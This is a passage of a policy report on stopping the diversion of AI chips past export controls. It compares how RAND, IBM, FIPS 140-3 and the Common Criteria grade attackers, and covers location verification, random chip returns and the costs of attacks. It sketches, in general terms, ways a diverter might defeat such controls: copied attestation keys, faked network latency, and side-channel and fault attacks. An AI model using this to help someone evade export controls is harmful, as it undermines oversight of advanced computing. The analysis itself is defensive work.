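What remains is detection from a distance. IAPS lists several signs that a verifier could look for:

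- a chip has never reported, or has stopped reporting
- its replies don't allow a usable estimate of its location
- it reports an implausible place, such as the middle of the Pacific
- its response time changes suddenly, which may mean that somebody has moved it

All of these can also have innocent causes, such as network changes or broken hardware. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in the US, which physically replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, an owner of 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. A dishonest owner could pass off a few dozen ruined or diverted chips as ordinary failures, but a thousand would be hard to explain.

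The verifier can also ask to see the chip. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which would require the owner to ship a chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within, for example, 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline makes it harder to bring the chip back from another country first. This check works even against a perfect copy of the attestation key, because a computer that answers challenges with the copied key can't supply the physical chip. Staff would have to watch for replicas and swapped serial numbers. The offices would need secure storage and training, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting with a few places where the risk of diversion is high.

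Tamper-evident protection would make such visits more useful, because an inspector could look for traces of an attack as well as confirm that the chip is there. Ansari considers this the right standard for AI hardware, by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of cheating at nuclear sites. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds two conditions: somebody must be able to inspect the chips, and a delay in stopping misuse must be acceptable. A chip hidden in an undeclared data centre fails the first condition, because no inspector would see the traces. Protection that erases the key when somebody opens the casing suits hidden chips better, because it doesn't need an inspector.

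Detection also deters diverters only if being caught would hurt them. A LessWrong post, *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, argues that states in an AI agreement would want to hide any cheating, and that the risk of detection would deter them if its likelihood, multiplied by the harm to them, were high enough. The same risk can deter a large cloud company, which has a reputation and a supply contract to lose, but not a shell company set up for one shipment, whose owners planned to close it anyway.

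### Jurisdiction

RAND's analysis of state attackers mostly assumes that a foreign country is trying to steal the weights in secret. RAND acknowledges that defence is much harder for companies in countries whose intelligence services use state power for domestic operations. This situation is an exception in weight theft but may be normal in chip diversion. A data centre operator in China who runs smuggled chips is breaking US rules, which Chinese police have no duty to enforce.

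A tolerant government already removes several obstacles. Nobody raids the workshop, and engineers can take their time and order equipment openly. The government can also refuse to help US investigators. Avellar and Grunewald note that even a central chip register would need help from foreign governments and resellers to cover sales between third countries, and that this help may not be available everywhere.

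O'Gara and colleagues warn that an internet provider who cooperates with the chip's owner could make response times easier to manipulate. This would mostly affect systems that estimate location from typical network speeds instead of from the physical limit. Taking control of a landmark server is more serious, because whoever controls its clock can make the measured delay as short as they wish. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing many servers near countries with a high risk of diversion, but servers there may also be easier for a hostile government to reach. O'Gara and colleagues describe one protocol that still works if attackers have compromised some of the servers.

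RAND's scale can't easily represent an attacker who has legal cover but few other resources. Legal cover and the interception of communications appear only at OC4 and OC5, together with at least 100 people and millions of dollars. A three-person repair shop in a country that ignores US export law has some of the legal cover and none of the rest. Legal cover doesn't give the shop a laboratory, and a government that ignores diversion doesn't necessarily lend its specialists to diverters. A verifier who treats every diverter in China as a state operation would therefore overestimate most of them.

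The assumption also holds better for some people in the same diversion than for others. A broker in Singapore or Malaysia may face local police who work with the US, while the final user does not.

### Quantity

The thief needs to steal only one copy of the weights and can then make as many more as they like. RAND lists two further requirements for using a stolen model: enough computing power to run it and knowledge of its architecture. RAND thinks a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

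Chips, unlike model weights, can't be copied, so each diverted chip adds only its own computing power. O'Gara and colleagues give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what developers use to train a frontier system. Some diverters will want only a few chips, for instance to run an existing model. But a diverter who wants to compete at the frontier has to defeat the protection on a great many chips and keep the chips working.

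Defenders in computer security usually have to stop every attack, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Petrie argues that the proposed off-switch, which locks the chip, can reverse this, because the attacker has to get past the security circuits throughout the chip without damaging the rest of it. The main goal in the paper is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, so a few unlocked chips would not count as failure.

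For an attack on many chips, the total budget matters less than how the cost divides into two parts. The one-time cost, F, pays for finding and developing the attack. The per-chip cost, v, pays for applying it to each further chip. If the diverter attacks n chips:

**Average cost per chip = F/n + v**

In a hypothetical example, attack A costs $1 million once plus $200 per chip, and attack B costs $50,000 once plus $20,000 per chip. Attack A might exploit a flaw in the chip's software that takes a long time to find but is quick to use. Attack B might be laboratory work that an expert has to repeat on every chip.

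| Number of chips | Attack A, average per chip | Attack B, average per chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000,200 | $70,000 |
| 10 | $100,200 | $25,000 |
| 100 | $10,200 | $20,500 |
| 10,000 | $300 | $20,005 |

The two attacks cost the same when:

**n = (1,000,000 − 50,000) / (20,000 − 200) ≈ 48**

Attack A becomes cheaper than attack B above 48 chips. Attacking 10,000 chips would cost $3 million in total with A and about $200 million with B.

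A fixed budget gives equally unstable results. With $1 million, RAND's limit for OC3, a diverter could develop attack A but would have no money left to apply it to any chips, or could apply attack B to 47 chips. With $10 million, the limit for OC4, the diverter could apply attack A to 45,000 chips or attack B to 497.

The one-time cost may also fall on somebody else. A diverter who buys attack A ready-made from its developers, or gets it from a friendly government, could apply it to 100 chips for $20,000 plus whatever the supplier charges. RAND warned about the same problem with states that reuse tools they already have. To rank diverters, one therefore needs to know how many chips they want, which attack they can use and whether they have to develop it themselves, as well as their budget.

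The formula leaves out chips that the attack ruins, and these could easily cost more than the attack does. Suppose a chip is worth $30,000 and attack A destroys one in twenty. For every 19 working chips, the diverter pays for 20 attacks and loses one chip:

**(20 × 200 + 30,000) / 19 ≈ $1,789**

A 5% loss rate raises the per-chip cost from $200 to nearly $1,800. A diverter who wants to run the chips can't afford to ruin most of them, though one who only wants to learn from them can.

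Time adds up in the same way. If attack B occupies one workbench for a day per chip, 10,000 chips would take a single bench about 27 years. Finishing within a year would require 28 benches and the experts to staff them. This is why Ansari thinks that even states could not sensibly probe or edit thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari thinks the greater danger from states is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture, because it would affect a whole production run. In the formula, such an attack has a very high F and a v close to zero.

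Some protections don't become harder to defeat as the number of chips grows. O'Gara and colleagues discuss limits on how many chips can work together as one cluster. An attacker could compromise a few devices and use them as a bridge between two permitted clusters, leaving the other chips untouched. If location verification uses a separate key in every chip, the attacker has to defeat each chip separately, unless they find a flaw in the whole system or take over the servers.

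### Duration

A theft of weights is complete once the thief has the file. Even if the victim finds out the next day, they can't make the weights secret again. RAND counts at least one case in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A diverter who fakes a chip's location has to answer every new challenge for as long as the chip is in use, through network faults, software updates and rule changes. Petrie's off-switch would be stricter. Each security circuit would start with no permission to run when the chip is switched on, use up its allowance as the chip works, and stop when none was left. Cutting the chip off from the internet would therefore disable it once the allowance ran out, whereas a chip subject only to location verification can keep computing offline.

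Repeated checks can turn a small chance of detection into a large one. Suppose a weekly check has a 1% chance of exposing a false location, independently of the other checks. Over three years, or 156 checks, the chance that the diverter escapes every time is:

**0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.21**

The diverter would be caught about four times in five.

The weakest part of this calculation is its assumption that the checks are independent. That assumption is reasonable for attacks on the network, where conditions vary, and O'Gara and colleagues expect that many measurements from many servers would make it difficult to fake one consistent location. It is less reasonable when the attacker has copied the attestation key. If a computer in Singapore holds the key and answers correctly once, it will probably answer correctly 156 times, so the extra checks add almost nothing.

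A different kind of check is more useful. Suppose a company has 10,000 registered chips in Singapore and has secretly moved 1,000 of them to Shenzhen, leaving copies of their keys behind. Every ping succeeds. If the verifier then picks 20 chips at random and asks for their return, the chance of choosing at least one that has gone is:

**1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88**

The company would need a convincing excuse for each missing chip, and it would face the same odds in the next round of requests. If it had moved only ten chips, 20 requests would have had about a 2% chance of finding one. Random returns are much better at catching large diversions than small ones, which suits a policy aimed mainly at large ones.

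The defender has this advantage only while the location checks continue and someone acts on a failed check. If a rule required only one check, shortly after installation, the diverter could move the chips the following week.

### Why moving every diverter up a grade does not work

Owning the chip gives an attacker many advantages, but grading every diverter one level above a thief with the same means on RAND's scale would misrepresent them. An OC2 diverter would then count as OC3, a grade that describes ten experienced professionals with up to $1 million, and buying a chip provides neither the people nor the money. The higher grade would overstate the diverter's staff and budget while still understating their access, which is already complete.

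A uniform adjustment to the grades would also fail to account for the number of chips, which affects some attacks' grades more than others. Judged by budget alone, attack B needs OC3 for one chip, at $70,000, and OC5 for 10,000 chips, at about $200 million. Attack A needs OC4 in both cases, because it costs slightly more than the OC3 limit for one chip and $3 million for 10,000.

In RAND's own extension of the scale to algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues revised the attack vectors, feasibility scores and defences. They could keep the five grades of attacker because algorithmic insights, like weights, sit inside an organisation that is guarding them. With diverted chips, an attacker with the same people and money faces a different task. The attacker's chances depend on how many chips they need and how long the deception has to last, which RAND's grades don't specify.

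## How does hardware security grade attackers who hold the device?

Makers of bank cards, payment terminals and security modules have assumed for decades that the attacker has the device. A bank sends cards to millions of customers, and any of them could take one apart. RAND's scores combine the effort of reaching a machine with the effort of defeating its security, but the hardware industry had to measure the effort of defeating security separately.

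Hardware security has used three grading schemes. IBM classified attackers, the US standard FIPS 140-3 sets levels for products, and the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security, scores individual attacks.

### IBM's three classes of attacker

In 1991 IBM launched the 4753, a hardware security module, and Abraham and others at the company proposed three classes of attacker to go with it. *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter by the security engineer Ross Anderson, restates them:

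- **Class 1, clever outsiders,** are often very intelligent but may not know enough about the system. They have moderately sophisticated equipment, and usually exploit an existing weakness instead of creating one.
- **Class 2, knowledgeable insiders,** have specialised training and experience. They understand parts of the system, can potentially get at most of it, and often have highly sophisticated tools.
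- **Class 3, funded organisations,** can assemble teams of specialists, analyse the system in depth and use the most advanced tools. They may recruit class 2 attackers.

IBM aimed the early 4753 at class 2 and its later 4758 module at class 3. Ordinary microcontrollers aim to stop only class 1.

IBM's classes take into account an attacker's knowledge of the particular product, which no column of RAND's scale records. RAND put disgruntled employees in OC3 because of their access, but IBM's insiders are dangerous because of what they know, even after they leave the company. A former chip designer who joins a smuggling network would still be a class 2 attacker.

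The classes have no headcounts, budgets or time limits, so two engineers could disagree about which class an attacker belongs in. They are also out of date. Anderson points out that class 1 attackers now rent class 3 equipment, and that class 3 has come to include commercial competitors and university teams. A focused ion beam workstation, which can cut and rebuild a chip's microscopic wiring, rents for about $100 an hour. RAND's $10,000 limit for OC2 would pay for about 100 hours, although the attacker would also need a skilled operator.

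### FIPS 140-3 grades the product

*Security Requirements for Cryptographic Modules* (2019), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard that federal agencies use for devices and software that hold cryptographic keys. Better known as FIPS 140-3, it has four levels and covers eleven areas, including physical security, software and key management. Its technical requirements come from the 2012 edition of an international standard. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) has replaced that edition but keeps the four levels.

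AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC* (2024), a guide from the chip maker, and a summary by the testing laboratory atsec (2019) set out the physical requirements:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| **1** | Ordinary production-grade components |
| **2** | Tamper-evident protection and an opaque covering that hides the inner workings |
| **3** | A strong enclosure or coating, resistance to probing through openings, and sensors on covers and doors that make the module erase its unprotected keys at once |
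| **4** | Detection and erasure across the whole enclosure, and protection against abnormal operating conditions and deliberately induced faults |

The levels match the value of the data and the setting where the module will be used. NIST's example settings are a guarded facility, an office and a completely unprotected location, and a diverter's workshop is most like the last. The standard mentions attackers only in passing, as "hackers, political activists, and economic competitors".

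Protection at the middle levels depends partly on someone watching the device. According to Anderson, by about 2000 the better security modules had their sensitive parts set in a solid block of epoxy. The assumption was that a guard would accompany the maintenance engineer into the bank's computer room and notice any cutting or drilling. An engineer left alone with the module for even a short time could get through the epoxy, and the owner of an AI chip has it unsupervised for years.

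The gap between levels 3 and 4 is also very large, because IBM engineers had proposed six levels and the US standard adopted only the first three and the sixth. Anderson writes that experts could often attack level 3 devices easily, and that many of the better commercial products aimed for an unofficial "level 3.5". A rule requiring level 3 for AI chips could therefore produce chips that keep out hobbyists but not a competent laboratory.

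Level 4 has a much better record. IBM's 4758 was the first commercial product to reach it, under the original 1994 version of the standard. Anderson and his students tried to break the module from 2000 to 2005 but never found a way to attack its hardware. They did find flaws in the banking software that most customers ran on it, which a programmer with access to the host computer could use to make the module leak keys. NIST warns that conforming to the standard is not enough to make a module secure.

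Strong tamper protection can also disable a device that nobody has attacked. A module that erases its keys when frozen can't be shipped reliably by ordinary air freight, because cargo holds can get as cold as −40°C. Anderson's group bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. A maker of AI chips would have to avoid disabling honest customers' chips in the same way.

Unlike RAND's scale, FIPS 140-3 specifies protections that a laboratory can inspect. A buyer can learn from a module's level which protections it has, but not how many people, months or dollars an attacker would need to defeat them.

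### The Common Criteria score the attack

The Common Criteria method for smartcards does estimate that effort. Its current rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) applies this version to certifications that began on or after 29 December 2025.

An evaluator looks for ways to break the product and gives each one points for the effort it takes. Every attack gets two sets of points:

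- **Finding** the attack (ENISA's term is "identification") covers the work of creating it and showing that it succeeds on this product. The result is a set of step-by-step instructions.
- **Repeating** the attack ("exploitation") means carrying it out on another unit of the product. ENISA assumes that a different attacker does this and has the instructions.

| Factor | Level | Finding | Repeating |
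|---|---|---|---|
| **Elapsed time** | Under an hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under a day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under a week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under a month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over a month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months | 6 | 10 |
| **Expertise** | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Experts in several fields | 7 | 6 |
| **Knowledge of the product** | Public information | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted information | 2 | 2 |
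| | Sensitive information | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical information | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ information | 9 | Not practical |
| **Access to samples** | Fewer than 10 | 0 | 0 |
| | Fewer than 30 | 1 | 2 |
| | Fewer than 100 | 2 | 4 |
| | More than 100 | 3 | 6 |
| **Equipment** | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Several bespoke types | 7 | 8 |
| **Open samples, or samples with known secrets** | Public or not needed | 0 | – |
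| | Restricted | 2 | – |
| | Sensitive | 5 | – |
| | Critical | 9 | – |

A proficient attacker can follow existing procedures and manuals, while an expert can invent or adapt attacks. Knowledge is restricted if the developer shares it under a non-disclosure agreement, and critical+ if only a few individuals have it. Equipment is standard if it costs up to €10,000, specialised if it costs up to €200,000 and bespoke above that. Open samples are units that let a tester run test software or bypass some protections.

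The evaluator adds the two columns together:

| Total | The product resists attackers whose potential is |
|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating |
| 16–20 | Basic |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-basic |
| 25–30 | Moderate |
| 31 or more | High |

An attack that is "not practical" on any factor counts as High, whatever its total. For elapsed time, "not practical" means the attack would take too long to be useful.

### Rating one attack

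Suppose a team wants to extract the attestation key from an AI chip, and every chip has a different key. The team spends three months developing a method. This work requires experts in two fields, documents that the maker releases only under a non-disclosure agreement, 25 chips and some specialised equipment. The team then writes instructions that let a proficient technician with similar equipment extract the key from another chip in three days.

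| Factor | Finding | Points | Repeating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Three months | 5 | Three days | 4 |
| Expertise | Experts in two fields | 7 | Proficient technician | 2 |
| Knowledge | Restricted | 2 | Already in the instructions | 0 |
| Samples | 25 | 1 | Fewer than 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Open samples | Not needed | 0 | – | – |
| **Total** | | **18** | | **10** |

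The attack scores:

**18 + 10 = 28**

If nobody can find an easier attack, the chip resists attackers of moderate potential but not those of high potential.

Suppose the team turns the method into a kit that costs less than €10,000 and lets a layman extract a key in under an hour. Finding the attack still scores 18, but repeating it scores only 2, for standard equipment. The total falls to 20, and the chip's rating drops two bands to basic.

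If all the chips shared one master key, ENISA would give no points for repeating at all, and the total would be 18.

### Where the points fit a diverter, and where they don't

ENISA's starting assumptions suit diverters much better than RAND's do. ENISA assumes that an attacker buys or otherwise obtains samples, then has unlimited time to analyse or modify them. In the general Common Criteria method, evaluators rate the attacker's "window of opportunity", but the smartcard rules replace this with the number of samples. The general method also doesn't score finding an attack separately from repeating it, as GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, notes in its training slides. ENISA separates the two because people who rely on certificates need to know how hard an attack is "once a script is published on the Internet".

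Time matters little to an attacker who owns the device, so five weeks of research scores 5 points and three years scores only 6. How long an attack can take before it becomes impractical depends on the system. An attack that takes a week is useless if the card issuer cancels a lost card's keys within days, but one that takes a year may still be worthwhile if the key works across the whole system. Where a general limit is necessary, ENISA suggests three to five years, after which issuers normally replace a generation of cards. A diverter won't report a chip as lost, so the limit is the chip's useful life.

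The scheme's points for samples fit AI chips badly because it was designed for cheap products. Nine AI chips at $30,000 each cost $270,000 but score 0, the same as nine smartcards that cost almost nothing. A machine at that price would score 5 as bespoke equipment. The sample score therefore understates how hard an attack is for a small group, though this matters less for a diverter who already plans to buy thousands of chips.

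Adding the two columns together also obscures the difference between how hard an attack is to find and how hard it is to repeat. An attack with 18 points for finding and 10 for repeating has the same total as one with 10 for finding and 18 for repeating. The two may be about equally hard for somebody who wants a single key, but the first is far more useful to somebody with 10,000 chips because it is easier to repeat.

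The score also does not depend on how many devices the attacker wants to defeat. The samples factor counts only the units needed to make the attack work, including, for example, any chips destroyed in failed attempts. At three days per chip, extracting 10,000 keys on a single workbench would take about 82 years, but the attack would still score 28.

The numbers look more exact than they are. ENISA expects the testing of a new chip to take about three person-months, and evaluators often estimate the effort of repeating an attack instead of carrying it out. The developer can dispute the points, and if the developer and evaluators cannot agree, the certification body decides. Like RAND's scores, the result is a judgement by specialists, but these specialists have examined the product in a laboratory.

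Scores can also fall after certification. Once a new kind of attack is established, certification bodies stop awarding points for the work of inventing it. The European Commission's rules allow a product to be reassessed when threats change, and a product that fails can lose its certificate, though this doesn't change the units already sold.

The method can also be applied to hardware other than plastic cards. The Commission's list of recommended security profiles includes one for a secure subsystem inside a larger chip. The maker of an AI chip could therefore, in principle, submit only the part that holds the attestation key.

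### What the hardware schemes leave out

| | RAND | IBM classes | FIPS 140-3 | Common Criteria for smartcards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grades** | Operations | Attackers | Products | Attacks |
| **Number of people** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Total budget** | Yes | In words only | No | No, only the price of equipment |
| **Time** | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| **Knowledge of the product** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
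| **Samples used up** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Finding and repeating** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **State protection** | At OC4 and OC5 | No | No | No |
| **Number of devices wanted** | No | No | No | No |

None of the hardware schemes accounts for a government that tolerates the attack. A team that works openly gets the same Common Criteria score as one that has to hide. Some equipment counts as bespoke because its suppliers restrict who can have it, and a state could remove that obstacle for a favoured team.

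The Common Criteria account for bribery only indirectly. Evaluators award more points when the developer closely guards the information an attack requires, and ENISA acknowledges that attackers may get open samples through collusion or theft. The points measure how hard the information is to obtain for an attacker who starts with nothing, but an intelligence service that recruited a chip designer years ago has already done that work. In IBM's scheme, class 3 organisations can recruit insiders, but their ability to do so isn't graded. RAND deals with bribery more directly, as a form of human intelligence.

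Supply-chain attacks are a similar case. Common Criteria evaluators can audit the sites where companies and their subcontractors design and make a product. But the points rate attacks on a finished unit, so they don't measure how hard it would be to plant a backdoor during manufacture. FIPS 140-3 sets requirements for development and delivery but doesn't grade which attackers could get around them.

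### What years of possession did to pay television

In pay television, many people own a protected device, and some of them have a strong reason to break it. Until the early 1990s, smartcard makers had few serious opponents. Anderson explains that someone who broke into their own phone's SIM card could only use it to charge calls to their own account, and that customers would not pay for serious security until about 1995.

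Satellite broadcasters changed this. Their signals reached all of Europe, but they usually had the rights to show films in only one or two countries, so they could not sell subscriber cards elsewhere. Many Europeans had been watching *Star Trek* from UK satellites until the broadcast became encrypted in 1993, and viewers in some countries could not buy it legally. Many computer science and engineering students started looking for weaknesses in the cards.

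Their findings soon reached people with no technical skill. In one early attack, a small device between the card and the decoder blocked the messages that cancelled a subscription. Customers only had to plug it in. Later, pirates extracted the secrets from genuine cards and sold forged ones. Many systems used the same secret key in every card, so pirates who extracted it once could supply any number of customers.

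RAND's scale would put a customer with a forged card at OC1. The people who broke the card were much more capable, and by the late 1990s some pirates were paying commercial laboratories, which usually looked for patent infringements, to reconstruct chips. A diverter could likewise be a broker with no engineers who buys a finished tool, so the holder's grade can be a poor guide to the attack the chip will face.

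The pirates also benefited from gaps in the law. Ireland and Canada at first had no laws against selling forged cards, and Canada, where many of the laboratories were, did not pass one until 2002. Anderson adds that some laboratories are now in China, where outsiders find the legal system harder to navigate.

The techniques spread to other targets. In early 1995 a fraudster cloned a card that gave Portuguese farmers rebates on fuel, and colluding petrol stations registered other sales to the cloned cards. The fraud reportedly brought in about $30 million.

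### How the makers answered

The broadcasters first defended against forged cards by storing spare keys and algorithms in every genuine card. When forgeries appeared on the market, the broadcaster sent a command over the air that switched genuine cards to a new key. The forged cards stopped working until the pirates repeated their attack. This defence worked until an engineer, Oliver Kömmerling, found a way to read a card's entire memory, including the spares.

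Card makers then moved the secret calculations into dedicated circuits, which pirates would have to reconstruct rather than copy. The first version failed because the circuits sat on a separate chip, and hackers could pick up the key as it passed to the main processor. The next version put everything on one chip. From 1995, makers also began to cover chips with a mesh of fine wires that triggered erasure of the keys if broken. In 1998 researchers showed that they could recover keys by measuring a card's power use. Every smartcard then on the market was highly vulnerable, and the discovery held the industry back for a couple of years.

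These answers would work less well for AI chips:

- **Updates.** A television card has to keep receiving messages to be of any use. An AI chip can keep computing offline, so its owner can disconnect it and refuse the update.
- **Key revocation.** When a broadcaster cancelled a key, the pirate's customers lost their picture. When a verifier cancels an attestation key, the diverter loses only a false location, unless the chip also needs regular permission to run, as with Petrie's proposed off-switch.
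- **New hardware.** A broadcaster could replace a compromised card quickly and cheaply and leave the expensive decoder in place. The attestation key of an AI chip is on the same piece of silicon as the processor, so a flaw in the circuitry around it would mean replacing the whole chip.

Unique keys are easier to carry over because they let the maker compare the cost of one attack with the value of one device. According to *SoK*, by Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, Microsoft made that comparison for its Xbox One games console. The company treated "every exposed pin" on the circuit board as a possible point of attack, but did not worry about attacks on the inside of the chip because it judged that these would cost more than several video games.

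Harrison and colleagues consider this a reasonable line for most products, except critical systems that face state attackers. Features on a circuit board are a hundred to a million times larger than those inside a chip, so the tools for attacking a board are much cheaper. The value of the device may also justify an exception. Five games at $60 each cost $300, while a $30,000 AI chip would justify spending up to a hundred times as much on each unit.

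## What attacker scales have been proposed for AI chips?

Four groups of researchers have classified the people who might try to defeat controls on AI chips. All four start from attackers who have the chips or can buy them, and each defines its own attacker categories instead of using OC1 to OC5.

RAND has also applied its framework to other targets. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it to algorithmic insights, and RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* applies Security Level 5 to buildings that run trained models for users. In both cases an organisation is guarding its own secrets, whereas a diverted chip is already in the attacker's possession.

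### Spending and fear of discovery

The earliest of the four schemes appeared in January 2024, a few months before RAND's report, in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. The paper proposes building export controls into the chips themselves. A hardened module on each chip would check for an up-to-date operating licence and stop the chip from working without one. Chip makers already sell many of the necessary features, but they did not design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker who has the hardware. How much stronger the features need to be depends on the attacker, so CNAS described three settings.

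O'Gara and colleagues adopted the CNAS definitions unchanged. IAPS applied them to location verification and added the protection, actors and uses in the table below.

| Setting | Spending on attacks | Attitude to discovery | Protection required | Example actors | Example use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minimally adversarial** | Little | Very averse | Basic security measures | US technology companies | Domestic regulation |
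| **Covertly adversarial** | Substantial | Wants to avoid it | Exceptionally secure software, hardware or both | Shell companies, and firms with suspicious ties to hostile governments, such as Huawei or Russia's VK | Export controls on large international companies |
| **Openly adversarial** | Very significant | Indifferent | Provably secure software, hardware or both | Rogue states and their intelligence agencies | Treaties and difficult export control cases, where other deterrence fails |

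An "adversary" here is anyone who tries to get around a control, including an ordinary company avoiding a regulation, so the table lists US technology companies too.

CNAS wanted to use the settings to guide a gradual introduction of on-chip security features. The Commerce Department would grant export licences according to the destination and the chip's security features. Early versions could rely on firmware updates and serve as an extra precaution for exports the government already planned to allow. Later generations would have stronger hardware, which testers would have to attack before anyone relied on it in a place like China. CNAS estimated that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate hardware security.

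At the bottom of the scale, the threat of punishment is the main deterrent. IAPS thinks satellite positioning would probably be good enough for a minimally adversarial company, even though the signal is easy to fake. Such a company gains little from cheating and could lose a lot if caught. Against a covert or open adversary, the method must be secure as well as accurate.

IAPS changed the meaning of the lowest class, perhaps by accident. CNAS defined it by how little attackers spend on attacks, but IAPS lists "low resources" in its table and says in the text that these actors lack specialists such as vulnerability researchers. That description fits US technology companies poorly, since some of them are among the richest in the world and employ many such researchers. They belong in the lowest class because they have strong reasons not to attack.

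The protection column is also vague. "Exceptionally secure" does not give an engineer a target, and "provably secure" is a strong claim about a device in the attacker's hands. A mathematical proof can show that a chip's logic follows its specification, but it can't cover every physical attack on the circuits.

IAPS also makes a distinction that would be useful in any scale. Some attackers need a chip to appear in one particular place, while others only need it to appear outside one country, which is easier for the same attacker to fake. A Russian company with a chip in Kaliningrad might want it to appear in Gdansk, about 100 km away in Poland. A Chinese company might not care where its chip appears to be, as long as that is outside China.

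### Designing for a billion-dollar attacker

Petrie names two attackers that the proposed off-switch should withstand. The primary one is a well-funded non-state group with significant hardware expertise, such as a clandestine $1 billion project, that wants to unlock chips at scale without being noticed. The more ambitious goal is to withstand a state that has the chips and tries to unlock them openly. This state may have helped design or make the chips, may know secret weaknesses in common encryption methods, and may already have the tools for sophisticated physical attacks.

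Several features of the design answer these abilities:

- **Physical probing.** The main type of security circuit checks licences with a public key, so it contains no secret for an attacker to extract.
- **Secret weaknesses in encryption.** A chip can combine circuits that use different encryption methods, and some circuits need no encryption at all.
- **Interference during manufacture.** Auditors would check the final design, then take apart a sample of finished chips and photograph the circuits.
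- **Hidden chips.** The chip stops when its permission runs out, so nobody has to find it or send it a signal.

The last feature matters most against a state acting openly. Such a state doesn't mind being detected, so a defence that only raises an alarm would do little to stop it.

Petrie gives the $1 billion figure as an example, and simple division suggests that it is generous. If the project unlocked exactly 10,000 chips, it would spend:

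**$1 billion / 10,000 = $100,000 per chip**

That is more than three times the price of a $30,000 chip. A group would have to unlock about 33,000 chips before the cost per chip fell to that price. A group that wanted 10,000 chips would find the project worthwhile only if it had no cheaper source of computing power. So the figure makes more sense as a safety margin than as a forecast of what a smuggler would spend.

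The project is also hard to place on RAND's scale. Its budget equals the OC5 limit, but an OC5 operation also has a state's specialists, infrastructure and legal cover. Petrie's group has hardware experts and money, yet it has to hide its laboratory from the authorities and can't order a phone company to intercept anyone's messages, so rating it OC5 would overstate its powers. OC4 doesn't fit either, because its budget limit is a hundred times lower and it still assumes state support.

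Petrie's state fits OC5 much better, apart from its openness.

### Which attacks work on thousands of chips?

Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI, for uses ranging from domestic rules to international treaties. Ansari divides attackers into three tiers by the attacks they could realistically carry out, and objects to writers who instead treat chips as either "tamper-proof" or not.

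| Tier | Attackers | Realistic attacks | What the defence should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Commercial actors avoiding licence fees or reporting duties | Mostly through software, such as altered firmware, disguised workloads or flaws in the licence check | Cheating costs more than compliance |
| **2** | Well-resourced non-state actors in permissive jurisdictions | Side-channel attacks and deliberately induced faults, on selected chips | Cheating costs more than compliance |
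| **3** | States with specialised semiconductor laboratories | Probing or editing circuits, full reverse engineering, and compromise of the supply chain | An attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find |

Ansari describes the tiers by their attacks and gives no budgets or headcounts, so two readers could disagree about whether a company with 20 engineers belongs in tier 1 or tier 2. But a designer can learn from the tiers what to defend against, which a budget alone would not show.

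The third tier is based on Ansari's argument that a state is more dangerous when it tampers with the supply chain than when it attacks chips in a laboratory, because a backdoor spreads to a whole production run, while laboratory attacks do not scale to thousands of chips.

This holds if every chip needs its own laboratory work, as it would if each had a separate, well-protected key. But a laboratory may need to study only a few chips to find a flaw that software can then exploit in all of them. The laboratory work would then be done only once, and a tier 1 company that could never have found the flaw could buy the result, much as customers of pay-television pirates bought devices from them. Ansari's tiers are therefore a better guide to who can develop an attack than to who can use it.

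The supply-chain route is difficult for a diverter because somebody would have to plant the backdoor before the chips were made, and the diverter would then have to get chips from the affected run. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacture of the most advanced chips, so China, for example, would have to compromise a supplier outside its control. Defenders still can't rule out such a backdoor. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) examined threats from design to manufacture and found that no single countermeasure gives enough protection.

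Ansari also questions whether Petrie's security circuits could withstand tier 2 attackers. Petrie allows about 40,000 transistors for each circuit. Based on smartcards and payment terminals, Ansari thinks this is too few once designers add protection against side-channel attacks and induced faults.

The objection is only partly convincing. A side-channel attack recovers secrets, and Petrie's main design has none to recover, although some of the alternative circuits do store secret keys. Induced faults are a real threat to every version, because they could make a circuit accept a false licence. But the chip has room for larger circuits. If each one grew fivefold, to 200,000 transistors, 10,000 of them would use this share of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100:

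**10,000 × 200,000 / 80 billion = 2.5%**

Whether the extra protection would work is a separate question, and only tests on real chips could settle it.

### Rating verification methods against diverters

The only scheme of the four that focuses on the chip trade comes from Avellar and Grunewald. They consider three adversaries:

- well-resourced entities with links to a state, which want to acquire or use restricted computing power
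- commercial actors that buy chips through shell companies or other intermediaries
- companies set up mainly to broker sales to unauthorised destinations

These categories describe roles in a smuggling operation. They give no figures for skill or money, only the phrase "well-resourced". Avellar and Grunewald used the categories to rate ten verification methods that the US could introduce within about a year.

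| Method | What it checks | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspections | Location | High |
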